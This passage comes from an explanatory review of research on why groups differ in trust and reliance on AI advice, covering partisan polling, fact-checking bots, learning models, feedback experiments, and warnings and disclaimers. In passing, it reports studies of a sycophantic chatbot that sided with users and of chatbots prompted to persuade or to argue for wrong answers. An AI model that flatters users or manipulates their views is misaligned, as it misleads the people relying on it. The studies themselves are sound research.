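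DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found a larger effect when they told people outright that a chatbot was biased. The 2,144 American participants each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control works as its supporters hope. ChatGPT argued for the economists' view over three rounds of conversation. Some participants first read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the opposing party. A stronger version added a picture of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a politician from that party.

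Without a warning, the conversation reduced agreement with the misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strong warning, the reduction was 0.86 points, which is 28% smaller (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), and with the milder one it was 0.93 points. The share of people who reversed their view completely fell from 34.4% without a warning to 22.1% with the strong one. The effect was somewhat larger among Democrats, but the difference between the parties was not statistically significant (p = .40).

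If the economists are right, the warning made people reject more good advice. But ChatGPT never argued for a falsehood in this experiment, so the results don't show whether a warning about bias also helps people reject bad advice. If it increased rejection of both by the same amount, it would have made people less willing to accept advice but no better at telling good advice from bad.

A brand name can have a similar effect to a warning. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied fact-checks by Grok and by Perplexity, a rival chatbot that also answers questions on X. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks from both made beliefs more accurate overall. When participants knew which model had produced the fact-check, their reactions split along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity.

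Together these experiments suggest that people react more to a chatbot's political reputation than to the slant of its answers. Participants in He, Horne and Nevo's study saw a list of each bot's news sources and colour-coded citations, so they could mostly tell which way the bots leaned, yet they followed both bots. The experiments also used different tasks, and people may defend a long-held economic belief more strongly than a first impression of a headline.

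A group can also be more likely than another to think an AI system is biased against it, but still trust AI more in general. Among DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants who saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. Yet Republicans view AI and the companies that make it more favourably than Democrats do.

### Are the gaps growing?

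Groups are polarizing if the gap between them widens over time, but not if the gap is large and stable or if opinion shifts equally in every group. Testing for polarization requires asking the same question repeatedly, because wording alone can create an apparent trend. Pew found in February 2026 that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, YouGov found 71% in May, and an AP-NORC poll reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) found 64% in October. This apparent rise and fall may not reflect a change in opinion, because 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure, while YouGov's published answers add up to 100% without an unsure group. Among Pew's respondents who gave an opinion, 75% thought AI was advancing too quickly.

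Pew has repeated three questions, and the results of each support a different conclusion about polarization. The figures on confidence come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The figures on concern come from Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, as reported by Mahoning Matters, a local news site in Ohio.

| | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
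|---|---|---|---|
| **Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, 2024** | 70% | 54% | 16 points |
| **The same, 2026** | 61% | 74% | 13 points |
| **Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, 2024** | 60% | 59% | 1 point |
| **The same, 2026** | 53% | 65% | 12 points |
| **More concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 2023** | 59% | 46% | 13 points |
| **The same, 2025** | 50% | 51% | 1 point |

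The parties have moved further apart on AI companies and closer together on concern about AI. On regulation, they have swapped positions, but the gap between them is about the same size. With samples the size of Pew's 2026 survey, chance alone could change a party gap by about 5 points between surveys, so it could explain the 3-point fall in the gap on regulation. The changes of 11 and 12 points in the other two gaps are too large to dismiss as chance.

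Democrats became more negative relative to Republicans on all three questions. The Democratic percentage minus the Republican one went from −16 to +13 on regulation (a change of 29 points), from −1 to +12 on companies (13 points) and from −13 to +1 on concern (14 points). Whether this shift narrowed or widened the gap depended on which party had been more negative at the start. The parties' agreement on concern in 2025 may therefore have been the point at which Democrats were overtaking Republicans. If both parties kept moving as they had since 2023, a new gap would have opened, with Democrats more concerned. YouGov's 2026 figures on serious risks fit this, but they come from a different question.

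Companies' reputations have shifted in the same way. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which scores the reputations of well-known companies, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). The party gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok.

Much of the change on regulation probably has little to do with AI. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys, and people tend to trust a government run by their own party. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of Republicans with at least a moderate amount of trust in information from federal agencies, regardless of subject, rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. Views of how the government handles AI moved in the same direction but by less. Partisanship may also explain part of the change on companies,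 if people associate AI companies with the administration, but neither Pew nor Axios tested that.

Two readings are also weak evidence of a trend. Navigator Research put Republicans' net favourability towards AI at +17 in December 2025, −1 in September 2026 and +15 in October. Comparing only December with September would suggest that Republican support had collapsed, but by October it was almost back to its December level. Net favourability exaggerates such swings because each person who moves from unfavourable to favourable counts twice. If each survey included 400 Republicans, chance alone could produce a change of about 13 points, so the September figure may be partly due to chance. It may also reflect the news that month that the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown.

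Differences between other groups have mostly narrowed. In 2024, men were 11 points more likely than women to report using chatbots, and by 2026 the difference was 3 points. In between, Pew changed its question from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever use one. The change affects both men and women, so it distorts the gap less than the total, but it could still explain part of the narrowing if more men than women had tried a chatbot once and given up.

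Age gaps have narrowed too. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) describes age as one of the clearest dividing lines in AI adoption, but a shrinking one. Young people's opinions on jobs have also moved closer to everyone else's, because their pessimism has grown faster. Gallup (2026) found that the share of people aged 18 to 29 who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, while the share among people aged 45 to 59 rose from 75% to 84%. The gap between the two groups fell from 13 points to 9. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, the share of all adults who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in the same series of polls, and reached nearly half among those under 30.

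None of these trends measures reliance. Bloom and Makridis found that Democrats were using AI at work more often than Republicans at the end of 2025, but much of the shift in opinion had probably happened by then. To find out whether the parties are growing apart in how they treat AI's answers, researchers would have to repeat an experiment like He, Horne and Nevo's every year or so, with the same mix of right and wrong verdicts.

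### When should groups trust AI differently?

A growing gap in trust would not show that either group is mistaken, since the system may work less well for one of them. For example, people whose language or dialect a chatbot understands poorly have good reason to trust it less than other users of the same model do. Polls cannot detect this, because pollsters ask people how much they trust AI without checking how often it is right for them.

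People who choose different chatbots can also get answers of different quality. He, Horne and Nevo's left-leaning bot correctly labelled 90% to 91% of false headlines and 88% to 91% of true ones. For the right-leaning bot, the figures were 85% to 91% and 80% to 86%. Both bots used the same underlying model, so the difference must come from the news sites each could search and the outlook each had to adopt.

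When participants could choose a bot, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. If we take the midpoint of each range, a liberal would have received a wrong or inconclusive verdict on about 11 of every 100 true headlines, and a conservative on about 15. The difference is modest because more than a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning bot.

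It could still matter to someone who cannot tell good verdicts from bad. As with the bank's loan officers, whether such a person should follow every verdict depends on the odds that the bot is right. The left-leaning bot was right about 90% of the time, so they should follow it if accepting a wrong verdict is less than 9 times as bad for them as rejecting a right one. The right-leaning bot was right about 86% of the time if inconclusive verdicts count as errors, which lowers the threshold to about 6. Someone for whom accepting a wrong verdict is seven times as bad should therefore follow the left-leaning bot and ignore the right-leaning one, whatever their politics.

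Renault and colleagues examined nearly 1.7 million fact-checking requests made on X in 2025. They found that people asking Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while people asking Perplexity were much more likely to be Democrats. The two bots gave the same rating on 52.6% of the posts both had rated. On 13.6%, one rated a claim true and the other rated it false, so the choice of bot can change the answer a person gets.

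There is no good evidence that Republicans got worse answers by asking Grok. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The human fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64% of the time, so some of the bots' apparent errors were on posts where people also disagreed. These figures don't give Democrats good grounds to reject a fact-check because it comes from Grok, or Republicans good grounds to accept one for that reason.

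## Why do users who start with different beliefs stay apart?

People who disagree about an AI system often keep disagreeing as they use it, even though they are all watching the same system succeed and fail. If one loan officer thinks the bank's software is right 85% of the time and another thinks 45%, a year of outcomes may not bring both close to the true figure. One reason is that people learn mostly from the advice they take, and the officer who thinks 45% takes none of the software's advice.

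### Learning only from the advice you take

Suppose an AI answers a certain kind of question correctly 75% of the time, and its users are right 60% of the time on their own. They consult it only if they believe it is more accurate than they are, and afterwards they find out whether it was right. A beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), can represent such a belief. It treats a person as if they had already seen the AI give *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones, so their estimate of its accuracy is

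a / (a + b).

Each new right answer adds one to *a*, and each wrong one adds one to *b*. Ann, Ben and Cara each start with a belief equivalent to 20 imagined answers.

| | Starting estimate | Experience | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 85%, Beta(17, 3) | 40 uses, 30 right | 78% |
| **Ben** | 45%, Beta(9, 11) | None | 45% |
| **Cara, with typical luck** | 65%, Beta(13, 7) | 40 uses, 30 right | 72% |
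| **Cara, with bad luck** | 65%, Beta(13, 7) | 2 uses, both wrong | 59% |

Ann trusts the AI too much, but she uses it constantly, so its errors lower her estimate of its accuracy towards the true figure. If it were right only half the time, her estimate would fall to 60% after about 50 uses and she would stop using it. Ben trusts it too little to consult it, so he never sees evidence that would change his mind. He gets 40 of every 100 questions wrong, when using the AI would reduce that to 25.

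Cara is barely willing to try the AI. She gives up if its first two answers are both wrong, which has a 6% chance of happening. She could also give up after a bad run later, and her total chance of giving up is about 20%. So if 100 people start with the same belief as Cara and use the same AI, about 80 will keep using it and learn how good it is, and about 20 will abandon it.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then wouldn't sit on a cold one either. They showed that people and organisations that repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or unfamiliar ones. Such people can seem cautious or set in their ways without being so, just as Ben and Cara can avoid a good AI without disliking machines.

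Few people avoid AI as completely as Ben. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the argument to people who use an option less when they think poorly of it but don't stop using it. Ben would need to use the AI a little over 20 times, and get right answers three-quarters of the time, before he thought it was better than himself. That would take about a month if he used it every working day, but nearly two years if he used it once a month.

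Denrell and March also found that slower learning weakens the bias, but makes people stick longer with options that really are bad. People do seem to learn slowly about AI. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images, and changed their estimates of its accuracy about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. If Cara gave each answer half its proper weight, her chance of ever giving up would fall from about 20% to 5%. But Ann would need about 100 uses, instead of 50, to abandon an AI that was right only half the time.

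Beliefs also carried over between tasks, even though the AI's accuracy was different in each. For every 10 points by which a participant's estimate was higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. This carry-over can spread a disagreement to tasks that neither person has tried, although a 10-point gap would shrink to about one point after two changes of task. It matters most for people like Cara, who would try the AI or avoid it depending on a difference of a few points. Part of the link may reflect lasting differences between people, since participants who generally trusted automation more also started with higher estimates.

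Poor performance by one algorithm can also make people less willing to use unrelated ones, according to work by Richardson and colleagues cited by Biswas and colleagues.

### When people see the outcome anyway

If one-sided learning preserves distrust, distrust should fade when people find out whether the AI was right even when they doubted it. In an experiment reported in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants judged across 50 trials whether an AI had correctly named the most common colour in a display of moving dots. The colours were in fact equally common, so participants had only the AI's stated confidence to go on. After each judgement they learned whether the AI had been right, so doubters saw as much evidence as believers.

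Participants learned to correct for both an overconfident AI and an underconfident one. Between the first ten trials and the last ten, their accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with the overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with the underconfident one. With a third AI, which was more often right when it reported low confidence, 44% of participants still judged at most 60% of cases correctly in the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in the other conditions. Those who worked out the reversal started with similar assumptions to those who didn't, but learned faster. People who start with the same belief and see the same kind of evidence can therefore still reach different beliefs about an AI.

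In an experiment by Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024), *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, the gap between players who often rejected an algorithm's advice and those who rejected it less widened over the game, even though both groups could see the outcomes. The 88 participants played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors for money against human opponents, with the algorithm advising them. After each round, they could see how they had done and how the other choice would have turned out. The half of the players who rejected advice less often rejected it 19.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for the other half.

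Players who started with different beliefs stayed apart partly because they judged the algorithm more harshly than themselves, counting a draw against it but not against their own choice. When they followed advice that contradicted their own choice, they rejected the next advice 16% of the time after a win, 28% after a draw and 37% after a loss. When they rejected such advice, they rejected the next advice 79% of the time after either a win or a draw, and 58% after a loss.

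The game also gave players only weak evidence about the quality of the algorithm's advice. Always following the advice would have raised a player's chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2%, and their score over 50 rounds by about 4.5 points. Luck alone gives that score a standard deviation of nearly 6 points, so a player who distrusted the algorithm could easily have finished the game with no good reason to change their mind.

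Early luck seems to have had a lasting effect, as it does for Cara. Players rejected more advice in later rounds if the algorithm had often been wrong in the first 20. *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* (Chacon, Kausel and Reyes, 2022) found a similar pattern over a longer period, among 401 people who made financial predictions for 18 days. When advice was inaccurate, participants used it less if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a person. Most of their reaction against inaccurate algorithms came early, and their use of the algorithms' advice then levelled off.

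But errors do not always drive people away. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller had 87 people make a series of forecasts and found no aversion to the algorithm immediately after it gave bad advice. If anything, participants seemed to appreciate it more over time. Some of the apparent effect of errors may also reflect differences between people. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants changed their beliefs on the next task 10.7% of the time after the AI made what looked to them like an obvious mistake, and 22.0% of the time otherwise. Adjusting for each participant's usual behaviour and the advice they were facing reduced the difference to less than one percentage point. Most of the original difference came from people who seldom changed their beliefs anyway.

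### When nobody finds out

Ann's excessive trust shrinks only because she discovers the AI's mistakes. Without that feedback, her estimate would stay at 85% however bad the AI was.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without feedback. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a chatbot and could change their answers. For the first four questions, the researchers told a "helpful" chatbot to argue for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one to argue for the wrong answer. On the fifth question, the chatbot always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often it changed the participant's mind.

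| | Told the right answers? | Helpful record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1, on a question the participant was unsure about** | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| **Experiment 2, on a question the participant was unsure about** | No | 90% | 89% |
| **Experiment 3, on a question the participant had confidently got right** | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| **Experiment 3, on a question the participant had confidently got right** | No | 38% | 48% |

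Participants relied much less on a chatbot with a bad record when they learned the right answer after each conversation. Without this feedback, the record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The third experiment is the strongest evidence because the researchers randomly chose who received feedback.

Feedback taught people how much to trust the chatbot in general, but it did not protect them from a reliable chatbot's occasional errors. In the third experiment, the chatbot's fifth answer was always wrong, and 67% of the people who had seen it get four answers right over-relied on it and gave up a correct answer. In the first experiment, where the fifth answer was right for about half the participants, the chatbot persuaded 82% of people when it was wrong and 76% when it was right.

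Reliance was also high from the start. A fourth experiment, in which everyone received feedback, compared chatbots with human advisers. The first time an adviser disagreed with them, participants deferred to the chatbot 83% of the time and to a human 50% of the time. After the chatbot had given four right answers, they deferred to it 90% of the time on the final question, which was not significantly more often. After a mixed record, they did so 55% of the time. A more closely matched comparison did find that a good record increased reliance, from 74% to 90%, so people can gain trust as well as lose it. But reliance has little room to rise when about four in five people defer to a chatbot before it has any record.

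People noticed more of the chatbot's errors than their behaviour suggests. Participants in the second experiment, who received no feedback, still said the unhelpful chatbot had been wrong more often than the helpful one, yet it changed their minds just as often. In the early conversations of the third experiment, participants without feedback gave way to 81% of the chatbot's correct objections and 48% of its incorrect ones. They caught many of its errors but did not discount what it said on the fifth question because of them.

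The experiments lasted one session each, most participants were psychology students, and nobody earned more for being right. Over months of use, people may get indirect feedback, such as when a recipe fails or a colleague spots an error. Jones and colleagues did not test this kind of feedback; their participants received either immediate, authoritative feedback or none.

Without feedback, people may judge an adviser by whether it agrees with them. Jones and colleagues describe earlier research by Pescetelli and Yeung in which people trusted advisers more when the advisers confidently agreed with them. Judging by agreement can also produce distrust. If a user is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions and an AI is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 55% of questions (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25). A user who blames the AI for every disagreement will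 therefore think it is right only 55% of the time. A user who is right 90% of the time would estimate 70%, so less accurate users, who need the AI's help more, would rate it lower.

### When following the AI hides its errors

Even regular feedback may not correct over-trust if following the AI affects which outcomes people see. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to decide whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw whether each patient recovered.

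Participants gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

The physicians' own decisions made the labels look accurate. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of them got the drug. To discover that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other.

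In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 when the correct rating was zero. Vinas and colleagues had expected physicians with more favourable views of AI to follow the labels more closely, but the first experiment showed no clear sign of this. The disease was invented, so the physicians could not use their clinical knowledge. Deferring to the labels may therefore have been reasonable at first, but it was less reasonable after 60 patients.

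The bank's loan officers have a similar problem. An officer who follows a mistaken recommendation to approve a loan will eventually see the borrower default, but when the system mistakenly recommends refusing a loan, only an officer who overrides it and lends will learn that the applicant would repay. For refusals, the hot stove effect is reversed, because distrustful officers get the evidence they need to correct their beliefs and trusting ones don't.

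### Attention, norms and identity

The explanations so far involve users learning about AI alone. Social influence and the wish to belong to a group could also keep their opinions of AI apart, but some of the evidence for this comes from research on other subjects.

People who dislike AI may notice its failures while enthusiasts notice its successes. This idea comes from research on confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information in favour of existing beliefs. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) cites studies of it going back to 1960. The rock-paper-scissors experiment is relevant, but its players were protecting their opinion of their own choices rather than a belief about AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that people in the United States and Britain who saw AI as risky reacted especially badly to political campaigns that used it to contact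 voters. This suggests that prior attitudes affect how people respond to AI, but it doesn't show that people with different attitudes notice different evidence.

Lasting disagreement does not prove biased attention either. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), a paper about AI systems that analyse data, points out that two analysts with different starting beliefs can reason soundly from the same evidence and still reach different conclusions. Someone who reasons honestly and someone who looks only for evidence that supports their view can also reach the same conclusion, so researchers have to examine how each person reached it to tell them apart. For trust in AI, that would mean recording which AI answers people check, and whether sceptics and enthusiasts check different ones.

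Denrell has used the hot stove effect to explain conformity and favouritism towards one's own group, but not attitudes to AI. It could apply to AI because group norms affect who gets experience with it. If everyone in Ben's office uses the AI and he goes along with them, he will probably come to think well of it within a few weeks. In an office where nobody uses it, he never will, and if Cara gives up there after two errors, she will have no reason to try again. The two offices could end up with different opinions of the same AI even if their staff started with identical views.

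Researchers have tested some identity-based explanations directly on AI. Wang (2026), in *Defending Human Identity*, reports ten studies of people who see relations between humans and AI as zero-sum. These beliefs made people more averse to AI by making it seem a greater threat to human identity, and people defended themselves by denying that AI was competent. The effect was stronger when the AI was superior to humans. Evidence that an AI is accurate might therefore increase these people's resistance, whereas in the learning model it could only reduce it. But Wang's participants all shared the identity at stake, that of being human, so these studies don't explain why political or professional groups differ.

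In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people talked to AI assistants with assigned personalities and opinions, and they found the assistants that shared their opinions more trustworthy. Greater trust may not change what people do with the answers, since political distance from a fact-checking bot made little difference to whether people followed its verdicts in He, Horne and Nevo's experiments.

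There is less evidence that using or avoiding AI has become a sign of political identity. The Washington Times (2026) reported that views of AI companies split along party lines between 2024 and 2026. But Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, and describe AI as not yet a strongly polarising issue. A trial registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, scheduled to run from August to November 2026, has some participants reflect on their cultural group before they make choices about AI's consequences. It mainly measures how participants divide a donation between organisations, along with their support for policies, so it will not show whether identity affects reliance on AI.

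### Staying apart or growing apart?

The learning model explains why some people stay apart better than why they might grow further apart. Ann's and Ben's estimates start 40 points apart and are still 33 points apart after Ann has used the AI 40 times. Only people like Cara diverge. They start with the same estimate, but the lucky ones end up about 13 points away from the unlucky ones. One-sided learning will therefore polarize a population only if enough people start out nearly undecided about whether the AI is worth using.

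A company that studied this population through its usage records might wrongly conclude that experience gives everyone calibrated trust. Ben would never appear in the records, and the unlucky Caras would soon disappear from them, leaving only users whose estimates are close to the AI's true accuracy.

Several studies have asked the same people about AI more than once, but they mostly report changes in average opinion, which can rise whether people converge, diverge or all move together. Participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) saw a chatbot as increasingly competent over successive sessions. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), more students reported rising trust soon after they began using a coding assistant, and more reported falling trust after extended use. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) found that people saw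 AI as more reliable over three survey waves, but the waves had only 21, 36 and 23 respondents. The 18-day study by Chacon and colleagues is closer to what is needed because it measured how much people used advice, but 18 days is a short time to form a lasting habit.

To show that users are growing apart, researchers would need to track the same people's reliance on AI for many months, including people who hardly ever use it. In each round of testing, everyone would receive the same mix of right and wrong advice, and the researchers would calculate each person's over-reliance and under-reliance rates. Users are growing apart if the differences between their rates increase by more than chance can explain. Following only the most and least trusting people from the first round would not be enough, because some of their extreme scores would be due to luck and would move back towards the average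 in later rounds.

The test sessions should not reveal whether the advice was right, because that would give Ben the experience he has been missing. But between sessions, the researchers could show a random half of the participants how the AI would have done on questions they had answered without it. If one-sided learning is keeping people apart, the gap should narrow in that half and persist in the other. If habit or identity is responsible, the gap should persist in both.

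## What happens when the same safeguard is given to everyone?

An AI adviser can protect people from its mistakes by withholding advice that is likely to be wrong. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to an adviser that does this. Self-rated experts became more willing to take its advice, while everyone else seemed to become less willing.

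### An adviser that sometimes gives no advice

The 455 participants each made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to get or how to invest retirement savings. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. They never found out whether they or the AI had been right.

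The AI gave 213 participants advice on every decision. The other 242 read that it would give advice only when the advice would be highly valuable, and on two of the first six decisions they saw only the words "No advice available". On each of the last two decisions, the AI recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen, and it did this for both groups. The table shows how often participants switched to that option. Experts are participants who had rated their own financial skills at about 3.7 or more out of 5.

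| | Participants | AI always gave advice | AI sometimes withheld advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-rated experts** | 115 | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 points |
| **Everyone else** | 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 points |
| **All participants** | 455 | 64.3% | 64.4% | About 0 |

If only the average had been reported, withholding advice would have appeared to make no difference, even though the gap between the two groups fell from 35 points to 15. The average also depends on who takes part. The same two effects would raise average acceptance by about 5 points at a company where half the users were self-rated experts, but lower it by about 3 points where only a tenth were.

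Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people find it tiring to keep reconciling an AI's advice with their own views. Experts who had sometimes received no advice rated the AI as less demanding than other experts did (2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.6), while everyone else rated it 2.8 in both conditions. But this difference accounts for only about 2.3 of the 15 points. Participants also gave these ratings after their decisions, so experts who had rejected a lot of advice may have remembered it as more tiring.

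Sometimes withholding advice seems to have kept experts receptive to it rather than made them more receptive. When their first answer was wrong, experts in the two conditions were about equally likely to accept advice early on (57% and 61%). Later, acceptance fell to 41% among those who always received advice but was 67% among those who sometimes didn't.

Irritation could also explain this. On the two decisions where one AI withheld advice, the other told participants to switch, even if they had already chosen a good option. Over the first six decisions, it disagreed with them about three times on average, compared with once for the AI that withheld advice. Experts who faced more disagreement from the AI that told them to switch were no less receptive later, but that condition had only 55 experts, too few to rule irritation out.

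The AI's advice was always sound, so the experiment measured only under-reliance and cannot show whether the experts would also have accepted more wrong advice. Experts who had sometimes received no advice gave more good final answers than experts who always received it (87%, compared with 78%), but 6 points of that 9-point difference existed before they saw the advice. Among the other participants, those who had sometimes received no advice gave fewer good final answers than those who always received it (85%, compared with 90%).

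The evidence that the two groups responded differently (p = .027) is stronger than the evidence about either group alone. Without control variables, the rise among experts falls just short of statistical significance, and the data for everyone else are compatible with anything from a 14-point fall to a 3-point rise. The difference between the groups was not significant when the researchers used a lower cut-off for expertise. How well participants had done on earlier decisions did not predict their response, which seems to have depended instead on how expert they felt.

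### A warning that only doubters heed

A safeguard can also appear to work while missing the people who most need it. In the split group of loan officers, half accept 98% of the system's recommendations and half accept 62%, whether or not the recommendations are correct. Suppose the bank adds a warning that the system makes mistakes, and that the officers who already doubt the system take it seriously while the others barely notice it. The average acceptance rate would fall, even though the officers who accept nearly everything had hardly changed.

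| | Wrong advice accepted, before | Wrong advice accepted, after | Right advice rejected, before | Right advice rejected, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepting half** | 98% | 96% | 2% | 4% |
| **Wary half** | 62% | 37% | 38% | 63% |
| **Average** | 80% | 66.5% | 20% | 33.5% |

The warning barely changes how the accepting half behaves, while the wary half now rejects 63% of the right recommendations. A manager who tracked only over-reliance would miss this and conclude that the warning had worked, because over-reliance falls from 80% to 66.5%. If the system is right 80% of the time, the average officer makes 40 errors per 100 recommendations, up from 32. The warning would still be worthwhile if accepting wrong advice were more than four times as harmful as rejecting right advice, but over 90% of the benefit would come from officers who were already wary.

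The opposite response could produce the same average. If over-reliance fell to 73% in the accepting half and 60% in the wary half, the average would again be 66.5%, but the gap between the halves would shrink from 36 points to 13 instead of growing to 59 as it does in the table.

Few studies of warnings show which of these responses is more realistic. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to an AI that was trying to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that language models can be prompted to persuade people and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in people's views by about 48%, without significantly reducing their general trust in AI.

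That figure is an average, and it could equally come from a strong effect on doubters or a moderate effect on everyone. Orchinik and Rand asked participants how much they trusted AI before the conversation, so their data could show whether the warning also protected the people who trusted AI most. They cite earlier findings that people who distrust AI are less persuaded by it, so a warning would have less persuasion to prevent among doubters. The AI argued about contested political questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the warning made people reject good arguments as well as bad ones.

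Warnings can also change what people think of an AI without changing its effect on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong slightly reduced their trust in it, but had no detectable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. This average result could hide opposite responses, as the average in the finance experiment did.

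People may heed warnings even when they are not inclined to believe them. A 2024 paper by Martel and Rand, cited by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, found that fact-checkers' warning labels work even on people who distrust fact-checkers. People who trust an AI too much might likewise heed a warning about it, although distrusting the source of a warning is different from trusting the thing it warns about.

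### Disclaimers and explanations

A disclaimer under every answer doesn't show which answers are wrong. It can make people warier of all of them, or prompt people to check, which helps only if they are able to. Bo and colleagues measured both over-trust and distrust among 400 people who answered difficult questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with advice from GPT-4o. The researchers made the advice right half the time and tested three aids. One was a disclaimer that told people to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. The other two highlighted words where the model's uncertainty was high, or gave the reasoning without the answer.

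| | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No aid** | 56% | 34% | 0.26 |
| **Disclaimer** | 44% | 29% | 0.70 |
| **Uncertain words highlighted** | 38% | 48% | 0.36 |
| **Answer left implicit** | 37% | 42% | 0.53 |

These d′ scores are rough, and none of the changes in under-reliance was statistically significant. Still, the disclaimer was the only aid that seemed to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance. The other two reduced over-reliance more but seemed to make people reject more correct advice.

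The disclaimer worked less well when the same people estimated how many beans or sweets were in a jar. The share who fully adopted bad advice fell from 32% to 21%, but the share who fully adopted good advice also fell, from 47% to 39%. The second drop could be due to chance. The disclaimer may have worked less well here because people can check an argument by rereading the question, but cannot easily check an estimate of beans they cannot see. If so, a disclaimer will help users who can check the advice and only make the others more cautious.

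Bo and colleagues found that people who used chatbots more often rated the advice more favourably but did not rely on it more. The experiment cannot show which individuals heeded the disclaimer, because each person answered only two questions of each kind. The experiment was also short, and the researchers warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day.

Explanations tend to have the opposite effect, as in the tutoring study, where they made people accept more verdicts, both right and wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes the same pattern in a large experiment with language models. An explanation might therefore help a wary loan officer who rejects too much good advice, but worsen the over-reliance of a more accepting colleague. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people treat the presence of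 an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, instead of checking what the explanation says.

Citing sources seems to work better than giving explanations. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), sources help people accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones. This may be because people can check a source, in which case sources would do little for users who never open them.

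### Displayed confidence

Unlike a disclaimer, a confidence score can vary from one answer to the next. Suppose the bank's system, which is right 80% of the time, accurately labels half its recommendations "95% sure" and half "65% sure". Suppose also that accepting wrong advice costs five times as much as rejecting right advice, and that officers have no other way to judge a recommendation. They should accept a recommendation only if the odds that it is right are better than 5 to 1. The odds are 19 to 1 at 95% and less than 2 to 1 at 65%, so officers should accept the recommendations labeled "95% sure" and reject those labeled "65% sure".

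For every 100 recommendations, they would accept 2.5 wrong ones and reject 32.5 right ones, at a cost of

5 × 2.5 + 32.5 = 45.

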